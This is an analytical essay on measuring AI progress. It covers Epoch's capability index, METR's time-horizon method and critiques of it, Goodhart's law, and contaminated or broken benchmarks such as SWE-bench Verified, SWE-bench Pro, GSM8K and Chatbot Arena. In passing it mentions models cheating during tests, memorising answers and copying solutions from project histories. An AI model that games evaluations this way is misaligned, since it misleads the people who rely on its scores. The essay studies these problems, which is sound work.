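According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These anchors fix the scale's zero and the size of its unit, but they do not make a step from 130 to 140 equal to one from 140 to 150. Estimates for individual models can also be quite uncertain. Epoch AI puts the December 2024 version of Gemini 2.0 Flash at 135.2, with a confidence interval from 124.3 to 136.9, which is more than half as wide as the distance between the anchors.

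The links between benchmarks also depend on how researchers express the scores. Costa compared six models on MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. With scores in log-odds, a gain on the old test corresponded to a gain 0.98 times as large on the new one. With plain percentages the figure was 1.31, and with logarithms of the scores it was 1.98. An analyst who joined the two tests using percentages could see progress appear to speed up by about 30% where one test replaced the other, while log-odds would show almost no change. Six models are too few for any of these figures to be precise. Costa estimates that even with log-odds, detecting a 10% departure from equal gains would take about 23 models tested on both benchmarks.

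### What does "twice as fast" mean?

A rate of progress is a change in ability divided by time, so progress can only be called "twice as fast" on an interval scale, where each unit represents the same amount of ability at the top as at the bottom.

On an index based on item response theory, equal gains multiply the odds of success on a given task by the same factor. Suppose those odds used to quadruple every year. If progress on the index became 1.9 times as fast, the odds would rise about 14-fold a year (4<sup>1.9</sup>). Researchers could test this prediction by giving old and new models the same tasks, as long as the tasks were neither too easy nor too hard for any of them.

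It is harder to say whether ability itself is growing 1.9 times as fast, because other scales can fit the same results equally well. If an index rises by 10 points in one year and 19 in the next, the second gain is 1.9 times the first. But on a scale that doubles for every 10 points of the index, ability goes from 1 to 2 to about 7.5, so the second gain is about 5.5 times the first. The figure of 1.9 describes ability only if there is an independent reason to prefer the index's scale.

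The mix of tests also has to represent the same construct over time. If newer benchmarks contain more mathematics and programming, and developers concentrate on those subjects, the index will rise faster even if other abilities improve no faster than before.

Claims about the rate of progress have differed even on closely related scales. Ho and colleagues found that estimated capabilities rose linearly over time. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* later reported that the best score on the index had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, with the change coming around the time reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* fitted several curves to four measures of capability and compared how well each curve predicted data held back from the fit. Three of the measures (the index, METR's time horizon and a separate mathematics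 index) showed strong evidence of acceleration. All three may share faults because the developers of the underlying tests tend to choose tasks that are easy to grade.

In November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express, METR found that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR described this as about two years of historical progress in one year.

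METR concluded more cautiously overall that Anthropic was probably improving its models on "well-specified tasks" about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but that a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the estimate may be too high because the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and because growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. On Epoch AI's index, however, the field's best models improved unusually quickly during much of that period.

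The estimate also depends on which models are included. An earlier estimate from Anthropic was 1.7, and Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic had not yet released. Outsiders have no scores of their own for those models, and Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. The acceleration in test scores is probably real, since even the lower end of the interval is well above 1. But this result concerns tasks with clear answers, and the public cannot check how well the index joins older tests to newer ones.

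Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had found no statistically significant acceleration in its own AI research. According to iXBT's *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026), a Russian news report, the company's index, which combines 92 tests, rose by 0.091 points a month before April 2026 and 0.118 points a month afterwards. The second rate is about 30% higher, and a real change of that size could easily go undetected in half a year of data.

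The two companies' results are compatible. An increase of 30% would be at the lower end of METR's range for Anthropic, and the two analyses split the timeline at different dates. If Google's progress had sped up in October 2025, as Anthropic's did, Google's baseline would include six months of faster growth, and the comparison would understate the acceleration.

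## Does a time horizon measure what AI systems can do?

A time horizon expresses an AI system's ability as a length of human working time. The usual version, the 50% time horizon, is how long humans take to complete tasks that the system solves half the time. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure because capabilities were clearly improving very fast in some sense, but it was unclear what this meant for the real world. Most people can imagine two hours of work, whereas a score of 150 on Epoch AI's index means nothing to someone who doesn't know the index.

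The measure uses human time as a proxy for how difficult a task is for AI. METR had some reason to expect this to work, because AI agents seemed to have more trouble stringing many actions together than carrying out any single one. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and a single mistake ruins the task. It will complete 69-step tasks about half the time. If its error rate halves, it will complete 138-step tasks about half the time. In this simple model, long tasks are harder only because they offer more chances to fail, and the horizon doubles whenever the error rate halves.

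### From task results to a horizon

As of January 2026, METR's suite has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, such as writing a function or training a classifier. Each comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If three people finish in 20, 40 and 80 minutes and a fourth gives up, the human time is the cube root of 20 × 40 × 80, or 40 minutes.

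This procedure produces no usable time for some tasks, for example because too few people succeed at them. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report that an expert's figure replaces the measured time for 29% of the tasks.

METR then runs each AI model six times on every task and checks the runs for cheating. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the next step is to fit a logistic curve that predicts success from human time:

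ln(odds of success) = α − β log<sub>2</sub> t

Here t is the human time in minutes, α is higher for more able models, and β is how much the log-odds fall each time the human time doubles. It is close to a Rasch model in which the logarithm of human time takes the place of difficulty. Suppose the fit for some model gives α = 4 and β = 0.8:

| Human time | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 96% |
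| 8 minutes | 83% |
| 32 minutes | 50% |
| 2 hours 8 minutes | 17% |
| 8 hours 32 minutes | 4% |

The chance of success is 50% where the log-odds are zero, so log<sub>2</sub> t = 4/0.8 = 5 and the 50% horizon is 2<sup>5</sup> = 32 minutes. For an 80% horizon, the odds must be 4 to 1, so log<sub>2</sub> t = (4 − ln 4)/0.8, or about 3.27, and the horizon is just under 10 minutes.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, though people often take it to mean that a model can work alone for that long. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the model has an even chance on every two-hour task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

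If a single mistake could ruin a task and every step carried the same risk of one, a model's 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, which is less than a tenth. The model evidently fails some short tasks for reasons other than their length.

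### How fast has the horizon grown?

In March 2025, METR reported that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An exponential curve fitted the data far better than a straight line or a hyperbola.

The January 2026 revision, Time Horizon 1.1, raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, mostly because a description was confusing, a task was easy to cheat on or the scoring had errors. The doubling times changed as follows:

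| Period | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row is the same partly because METR reused its old estimates for the oldest models instead of retesting them. In the last row, the horizon grows about 10-fold a year on the original tasks and about 17-fold on the revised ones. The two trends include somewhat different sets of models, but the estimates for individual models also changed. On the original tasks, GPT-5 had a horizon of 138 minutes, about 26 times the 5.4 minutes for the March 2023 version of GPT-4. On the revised tasks, GPT-5 had a horizon of 214 minutes, about 61 times the 3.5 minutes for the same version of GPT-4.

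Neither model had changed. METR also moved its tests to different software, which had a relatively small effect on the estimates. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and accepts that the revision slightly changed the quantity it was estimating. Most of the new estimates were within the old confidence intervals, so the revision is unremarkable. The same uncertainty is a reason not to give much weight to the difference between a doubling time of 109 days and one of 89 days.

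### Running out of long tasks

To find where a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. METR estimated the model's horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours.

To see why the upper end is so uncertain, suppose a model solves 80% of one-hour tasks and 60% of 16-hour tasks, and the suite has nothing longer. The fitted curve must then extend past the data to reach 50%.

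| Success on 16-hour tasks | Estimated 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 55% | 26 hours |
| 60% | 50 hours |
| 65% | 150 hours |

A change of five percentage points can triple the estimated time horizon. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, so five points amount to one or two of those tasks. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 and used estimates for the others.

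In May 2026 the estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, reached 16 hours. METR added a notice that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above that, so the size of the jump supports only limited conclusions. The notice gives no reason to doubt that the model is strong, since it reached the top of the range the tasks can measure.

### The November 2026 update

METR published a new version of the chart on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new suite has tasks that should take people far longer than the earlier ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

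That is about 110 days, between the two most recent doubling times in Time Horizon 1.1. Rapid growth has therefore continued over a range the old tasks could not cover. It is harder to say whether growth has sped up or slowed down since January, because METR has changed the tasks again.

METR also tested models on more open-ended work that might matter for automating AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of these tasks, based on reporting by MIT Technology Review. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

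The contrast may arise because developers improve models by reinforcement learning, which works best when a computer can check the answer, as it often can in programming and mathematics. It is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as when choosing a research direction. Two tasks are a small sample of judgment, and METR's own staff graded the evaluations. Still, a single length of time poorly describes the abilities of a model that completes a week of programming but cannot design a useful evaluation.

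### What is METR estimating?

Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's public results for 26 models on the 228 tasks of Time Horizon 1.1. They began by defining the quantity that METR's curve is meant to estimate, which statisticians call the estimand. Imagine drawing tasks at random from some distribution D. For model *j*, let

p<sub>j</sub>(t) = the average chance of success on tasks from D with human time t

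The 50% horizon is the human time t at which p<sub>j</sub>(t) = 0.5. This value is unique only if success becomes steadily less likely as t increases.

Under this definition, a horizon describes a model together with a distribution of tasks. A new task suite can therefore change the horizons of old models even if both estimates are correct, as may have happened with GPT-4 and GPT-5. "The time horizon of GPT-5" is incomplete without the task distribution, just as a language model's loss is incomplete without the text it was measured on.

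A well-defined estimand can still fail to represent the capability people care about. Nguyen and Fithian give five questions to ask about its construct validity, which in plain terms are:

1. Do the tasks represent real ones well enough that solving them shows the capability of interest?
2. Can one number for each task's difficulty and one for each model's ability describe the results well?
3. Does human time mean the same thing for every task, does it capture something relevant, and have people measured it well?
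4. Does human time predict how difficult tasks are for AI?
5. Does the same change in human time correspond to the same change in difficulty at every length?

They assume that the answers to the first three are yes, and test only the last two. Their results give some reason to doubt the second assumption, or at least METR's simpler version of it. If human time and general ability determined the chance of success and each run were independent, a model's repeated runs on a task would all have the same result about 60% of the time. The actual figure was 83%. Success therefore depends heavily on features of the task other than its length, or on how well the task suits the particular model.

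### Converting human time to difficulty

METR's curve assumes that difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time, so that every doubling adds the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line with a flexible curve:

ln(odds of success) = α<sub>j</sub> − β f(log<sub>2</sub> t)

The function f converts human time to difficulty. The only requirements are that f never decreases as human time increases and that it is the same for every model. A fuller version also allows individual tasks to be harder or easier than their length suggests, and allows these deviations to be correlated among related tasks.

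The fitted f is close to a straight line over most of the range but almost flat from 2 to 30 minutes, so METR's half-hour tasks are on average barely harder for an AI model than its two-minute tasks.

To check that the bend was real, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly hid about a fifth of the task families (groups of related tasks), fitted the curves to the remaining tasks and predicted results on the hidden ones. Both versions of their flexible curve predicted better than the straight line on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, largely from the GPT-4 period. For the strongest models, the straight and flexible curves nearly coincide, so the correction has little effect on recent estimates.

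Nguyen and Fithian compared their results with a straight-line version that Alexander Barry had tested for METR in March 2026. METR originally gave each model its own slope β. Barry found that a single slope shared by all models predicted hidden results better, and that fitting a separate flexible curve to each model did not improve on the shared slope. Nguyen and Fithian's flexible curve probably did improve on it because all the models share the curve, so every model's results help determine its shape.

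The choice of slope also affects claims about reliability. With a shared slope, the 80% horizon is the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every model. The Decoder noted that Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was about the same as that of older models, although its 50% horizon was a record. This is possible only if the slopes differ, so it is weaker evidence that reliability has not improved than it appears.

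### Are equal jumps equal?

METR's chart has a logarithmic axis, so the tenfold rises from 3 to 30 minutes and from 30 minutes to 5 hours look the same size. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that the first is much easier for a model to achieve.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that tasks of 3 minutes, 30 minutes and 5 hours have difficulties of 2.0, 2.3 and 5.3, and β is 1. For simplicity, suppose all tasks of the same length are equally difficult.

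| Change in horizon | Gain in ability needed | Success on the longer tasks beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 30 minutes | 0.3 | 43% |
| 30 minutes to 5 hours | 3.0 | 5% |

A model with a 3-minute horizon solves 43% of half-hour tasks, so it needs to improve only slightly to reach 50%. A model with a half-hour horizon solves 5% of five-hour tasks and has to improve ten times as much to reach 50%. Both horizons would grow tenfold, so someone who saw only the horizons would think the two models had made equal progress.

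The published chart is less misleading than this suggests. Each of Nguyen and Fithian's fits also gives each model an ability score, α. To turn the score into a horizon, they find the difficulty at which the model has an even chance of success, then use f in reverse to convert that difficulty to minutes. When they skipped this conversion and only rescaled the ability scores to fit METR's axis, the scores were almost identical to METR's published estimates (R<sup>2</sup> = 0.996), and visibly closer to them than the refitted horizons were.

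METR's straight line is therefore close enough to the truth across the whole suite to recover the models' abilities, but METR ignores the flat stretch when it converts those abilities to minutes. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that METR may inadvertently be estimating a different construct, and that the estimate should not be called a time horizon if f really bends. They think it may still be valuable as a measure of ability.

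This partly supports using METR's chart to compare rates of progress, because equal distances on it correspond to roughly equal gains in ability on the Rasch scale, including in the 2 to 30 minute range. The minutes themselves are least trustworthy in that range, so GPT-4's horizon of about four minutes may not be literally accurate. The Rasch scale is also only one of several that could fit the same results. Nguyen and Fithian question what a given multiple of the horizon means, but they do not dispute the exponential growth in METR's data.

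Their analysis also gives reason for caution about longer horizons. The tasks they studied take people up to 30 hours, and difficulty may not keep rising at the same rate beyond that. A small improvement could increase the horizon tenfold if tasks of 40 and 400 hours were almost equally difficult for AI, while a large improvement might barely change it if difficulty rose steeply. The tasks in METR's November update extend into this range, so their conversion curve needs the same check.

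### Does human time predict difficulty in other work?

On METR's software tasks as a whole, human time predicts difficulty for AI well. Evidence from other work is less favourable.

METR's Thomas Kwa and Vincent Cheng examined other domains in July 2025. According to METR, horizons in these domains showed similar exponential growth, though from different levels. But Nguyen and Fithian report that the time humans took was only weakly correlated with AI success on tasks that required understanding video, which led METR to question whether the measure was sound there. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

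Nguyen and Fithian also cite a 2026 study by Matthias Mertens and colleagues, which used thousands of evaluations in which workers judged how well AI did a broad range of tasks from the labour market. How long a task takes humans was a poor predictor of AI success.

When task length only weakly predicts success, a model's time horizon is unstable as well as less meaningful. Suppose a model solves 55% of ten-minute tasks and 45% of ten-hour tasks, and its success rate falls steadily with the logarithm of task length. Its 50% horizon is about 77 minutes. If a new model is five percentage points better at every length, its horizon is ten hours. A report of an almost eightfold increase would be accurate, even though the new model is only slightly better at tasks of each length.

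Task length is also a limited predictor of agents' success inside an AI company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete the company's own research tasks without help. In October 2026, they succeeded at 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. In a breakdown by task type, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs but 25% of tasks writing code to run finished models. The 54-point gap between these types is much larger than the 11-point gap between the two lengths, though the types may also differ in length.

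Where human time fails to predict difficulty, evaluators can still estimate difficulty directly from which AI models solve which tasks, as in the Rasch model, and then look for another feature that explains it. Nguyen and Fithian suggest, for example, that human time may not be the best measure for tasks done by robots. Without a good replacement, however, evaluators lose the familiar unit that made the time horizon attractive.

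### Can people supply reliable times?

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR based its results on a very small, biased sample of its peers. METR describes the people it hires as skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities. These credentials suggest that they are competent, but do not show that the sample is large enough or representative.

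How much the choice of people matters depends on whether a reader cares about the horizon or its growth. If a different group took twice as long on every task, every horizon would double and the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data with allowance for several kinds of uncertainty in the human times:

| Change to the analysis | Effect |
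|---|---|
| Include uncertainty about each task's human time | Confidence intervals for horizons widen by 14% |
| Take failed human attempts into account | Horizons rise by 28–47% |
| Shift all times by the typical difference between people | Horizons change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction |
| Any of the variations tried | Doubling time changes by less than 10% |

METR estimates how long a task takes people by averaging only the successful attempts. If slower people tend to give up on a hard task, this average understates the time a typical person would need. Taking the failed attempts into account lengthens the human times and therefore the horizons.

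ErnestScribbler could not determine from the available data whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, long tasks would look too short compared with easy ones. Recent models would then have longer horizons than METR reports, while older models would be less affected, so the true growth in horizons would be faster than reported.

The biggest difference between METR's timed work and ordinary work is that the participants, like the AI agents, start without knowledge of the project. METR therefore compares its two-hour tasks with what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, and says that someone who already knew the project would probably need less time. This affects the third of Nguyen and Fithian's questions, because a newcomer and an experienced employee do different amounts of work in an hour.

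In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Naam notes that METR's use of newcomers might account for as much as a factor of ten. The rest of the gap is uncertain because the longer horizons come from a rule of thumb relating METR's older horizons to scores on a capabilities index, extended beyond the data that supported it. OpenAI's tasks also come from a different distribution than the benchmark tasks, so their horizon would differ even if every number were exact.

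### Is success half the time enough?

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects to the alarmed reaction to Claude Mythos Preview. Marcus mentions an earlier critique, written with Ernest Davis, of how METR designed and carried out the test, but mainly argues that 50% success is a low bar and that reliability has been the central problem with generative AI. At a success rate of 80% or 95%, METR's existing tasks still left plenty of room for improvement. Naam puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at four hours.

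METR replies that measuring a 99% horizon would need many more tasks, all of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could ruin the result. It also says that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, and it expects the same at higher levels. Marcus is right that the chart provides no direct evidence about 99% reliability, which matters a great deal if nobody checks the model's work. But using a 50% threshold does not invalidate the trend, because a model that used to fail at a task and now succeeds half the time has improved. Where people can easily check an answer, even a 50% success rate may be useful.

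Marcus also stresses that the results concern software, not general intelligence, and METR agrees. Another complaint is that the chart does not show what caused the improvement. Much of the recent progress may have come from code interpreters, checking tools and other software around the model. That would matter to someone studying whether making models larger still improves them, but less to an employer, who can use the tools together with the model.

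Witkin's strongest objection is that the tasks are unrealistic. METR itself had listed several ways they differ from real work. A computer must be able to score each task, so tasks tend to be less open-ended and to need fewer value judgments. The AI doesn't cooperate or compete with other agents, limited resources rarely matter, and mistakes rarely have severe consequences. Most of these differences make the tasks easier for AI than real work. If the construct is the ability to do a software engineer's job, the task suite underrepresents it, in Messick's terms.

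METR's own research supports the objection. Agents did worse on its messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. METR therefore says an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs. Witkin goes further and finds it hard to say what the benchmark shows of substance. That seems too strong, because the results show rapid improvement on demanding, well-specified software tasks, and people pay for that kind of work too.

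The problem gets worse as horizons lengthen, because a month of human work usually involves collaboration, changing requirements and feedback from a manager, while METR's tasks are self-contained. Each task must also be a coherent unit of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them separately. METR (2026) asked whether a three-year horizon would mean that a model could replace someone on a three-year project with the usual feedback, or that it could do the whole project without any. METR said there was no right answer, because none of its tasks involved repeated interaction with a person.

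## Why do benchmarks stop measuring what they were built to measure?

A benchmark can be a good measure when its developers release it and a poor one two years later, even if nobody changes a question. There are four common reasons:

- Contamination: test questions or answers get into a model's training data.
- Flawed items: once models solve nearly all the sound questions, differences in score depend mostly on the broken ones.
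- Selection: developers run many tests and report the best result.
- Training aimed at the test: practice on similar tasks can raise the score more than the ability.

Competition makes all of these more likely. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) observes that machine-learning researchers justify new algorithms largely by beating the best existing result on a benchmark.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) quotes the better-known version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

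In the simplest case, nobody cheats or even changes their behaviour. Suppose each model's score is its ability plus independent random noise, both normally distributed, and the test has a reliability of 0.8. Scores average 50, with a standard deviation of 10. A buyer picks a model because it scored 70, two standard deviations above the mean. The best estimate of its ability is

50 + 0.8 × (70 − 50) = 66

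which is only 1.6 of those standard deviations above the mean. A model with a very high score has probably been lucky as well as able, and on average luck accounts for 4 of this model's 20 extra points.

This version of Goodhart's law is mild because a higher score still indicates higher ability. The buyer therefore chose sensibly, and anyone who knows the score's reliability can correct the estimate. For that reason, *Embedded Agency* (2019) considers it the easiest version to overcome.

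### When optimisation does more damage

The correction fails if the errors are occasionally enormous. *On Goodhart's law* analyses the case where extreme errors are more common than extreme values of the target. Among the top scores, a higher score can then correspond to a lower value of the target.

For example, take 1,000 models like those above, but suppose ten of them have seen the answers and score 95 whatever their ability. A model that scores 75 still probably has an ability of about 70. But hardly any model could score 95 without seeing the answers, so a model with that score has almost certainly seen them, and the best estimate of its ability is the average, 50. A buyer who picks a model with the top score can expect to do no better than one who picks at random.

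David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant call the simple case of noise "regressional" and distinguish three other ways a measure can fail, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises:

- Extremal: the relationship between score and target changes at extreme values. A coding test might track skill well up to 80% and then stop, because the remaining tasks are broken.
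- Causal: the score and the target are correlated, but raising one does not raise the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be long, so an automatic grader may learn to reward length, and optimising for its approval then produces longer answers that are no better.
- Adversarial: someone manipulates the score. This could be a developer, or a model that cheats during the test.

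### The flaws in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, a coding benchmark from 2023, uses problems that programmers reported and fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the report and the code as it was before the fix, and must write its own fix. It succeeds if its code passes hidden tests, which check that the problem is gone and that everything else still works.

Many of the original SWE-bench tests were unfair, so OpenAI had experts review 1,699 of the problems and kept 500. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented these 500 as a more reliable test of whether models can solve real software issues. OpenAI also used them to track how well models could act autonomously, as part of its safety policy.

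By February 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the test were to blame, OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems:

| Flaw | Share of audited problems | Example |
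|---|---|---|
| Tests demand details that the description leaves open | 35.5% | The tests need a function with a particular name that the description never mentions |
| Tests check for features that the description omits | 18.8% | The original fix dealt with three faults, but the description covers one |
| Other | 5.1% | |

The 59.4% figure applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited, out of 500 in the benchmark. OpenAI chose problems that models often failed, because those were the most likely to have unfair tests. The 82 flawed problems it found make up 16.4% of the benchmark, but it did not audit the other 362. If those 82 were impossible and the rest were fair, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%, not much more than the best model.

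But GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, from the Django project, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the problem description did not explicitly specify. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. Solving those 31 problems adds 6.2 percentage points to a model's score, about as much as the best score had risen in six months.

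OpenAI then used GPT-5 to probe GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for memorized details of each problem, over up to 15 turns. Each model reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Gemini did so for one problem when given only its identifier.

This is convincing evidence that the models had seen some of the answers. OpenAI reports that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, but does not estimate how much this raised the total score. It concludes that improvements on the benchmark no longer reflect meaningful improvements in real-world programming. That is plausible for the last few points gained, but the audit provides little evidence about the much larger rise before them.

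Contamination does the most damage when the remaining tasks are flawed, because a model can pass an unfair test by remembering what the test requires. In this invented example, a benchmark has 84 sound tasks and 16 flawed ones:

| Model | Sound tasks solved | Flawed tasks solved | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, weaker | 20 | 0 | 20% |
| Early, stronger | 40 | 1 | 41% |
| Late, better programmer | 82 | 1 | 83% |
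| Late, has seen more answers | 79 | 8 | 87% |

The flawed tasks hardly affect the comparison between the early models, but they put the late models in the wrong order.

### What happened to its replacement

In the same post, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark from Scale AI with longer and more realistic tasks. SWE-bench Pro had shown fewer and milder signs of contamination under the same kind of questioning. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

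OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of this benchmark too. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents with access to the code investigated these tasks, and a researcher reviewed their findings and judged 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) to be broken. In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task and judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark on 8 July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. The true share could be higher, because neither review covered tasks the filter had not flagged.

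The broken tasks cannot all be impossible. A score of 80.3% means that the best model passed about 587 tasks. If all 200 broken tasks were impossible, no model could pass more than 531, so this one must have passed at least 56 of them. Some had tests so lax that an incomplete fix could pass, but the agents' review found this fault in about 30 tasks (4.1% of the benchmark), too few to account for all 56. In other cases the model may have guessed the unstated requirement or known the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

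The flaws also cannot explain the whole rise in scores. Using the engineers' higher count, broken tasks could add at most 34 points, and only if models failed all of them at the start and passed all of them at the end. The score rose by 57 points, so at least 23 came from tasks that neither review judged broken. Models probably did improve a lot at these tasks, although copying and contamination may also have contributed there.

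OpenAI's own models compete on both benchmarks, so an independent audit would be stronger evidence. But OpenAI published descriptions and tests for several named problems in SWE-bench Verified, which anyone can check. It blames many of the flaws on the source of the tasks. Programmers wrote the original reports and tests for one another, often during long discussions, rather than as self-contained exam questions.

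OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new benchmarks specifically for testing models, which may be hard. Lambert (2026) argues in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that AI researchers know much better how to raise scores than how to create meaningful benchmarks for the best models.

### Fresh questions for GSM8K

Outsiders can rarely search a model's training data for test questions. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) examined 30 language models and found that developers had published enough data for others to judge the overlap between training and test data for only nine of them. Researchers can also test for contamination by writing new questions and checking whether models score lower on them.

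For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Scale AI had people write 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K without help from language models. The researchers then checked that the new problems resembled the old ones. People asked to pick out the one new problem among five succeeded 21.8% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. The new problems were also not harder, since people solved an average of 4.4 of them in 15 minutes, compared with 4.1 of the old ones.

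The drops of up to 8% mentioned earlier did not mean the affected models could not reason. Phi-2 lost 6% but still solved over half of the new problems, about as many as a model with more than 25 times the parameters.

Memorisation explained only part of the drops. Models that gave the original test questions a higher probability, a sign that the questions were in their training data, tended to lose more. But one of the models with the largest drops showed little sign of having memorised the test, and the Llemma models, whose training data contained a few GSM8K problems, did about as well on the new problems as on the originals. The researchers suggest that developers may also have overfitted indirectly, by collecting training data similar to the benchmark or by keeping whichever version of a model scored best on it.

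New questions in the same style can detect only some of this. A model trained on millions of GSM8K-style exercises, like those in TinyGSM, should do well on both the original and the new questions, whether or not it is good at other kinds of mathematics.

### Publishing the best of many results

Selective reporting can inflate scores even when the questions are always new. On Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models, users enter any prompt they like, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model similar to the Rasch model turns the votes into scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the Arena let some companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before releasing Llama 4.

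To see how much this could help, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice without telling the Arena. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

The scores of the two copies had margins of error of about 20 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 10. If a company tests several equally good versions and publishes only the highest score, it can expect to overstate their quality by:

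| Versions tested | Expected overstatement |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |

In practice the versions differ in quality, so the winner is probably better than the others as well as luckier. Trying many versions is fine if the company retests the winner and publishes only the second result, because luck in the first test will not carry over to the second.

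Companies can also train for the Arena on the prompts that users send to their models. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the Arena's data. In an experiment, the researchers increased the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test that uses similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its performance on other tasks improved little. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the Arena and had complained that users saw its model too rarely. They disclose this, and it does not undermine the result for the two identical copies.

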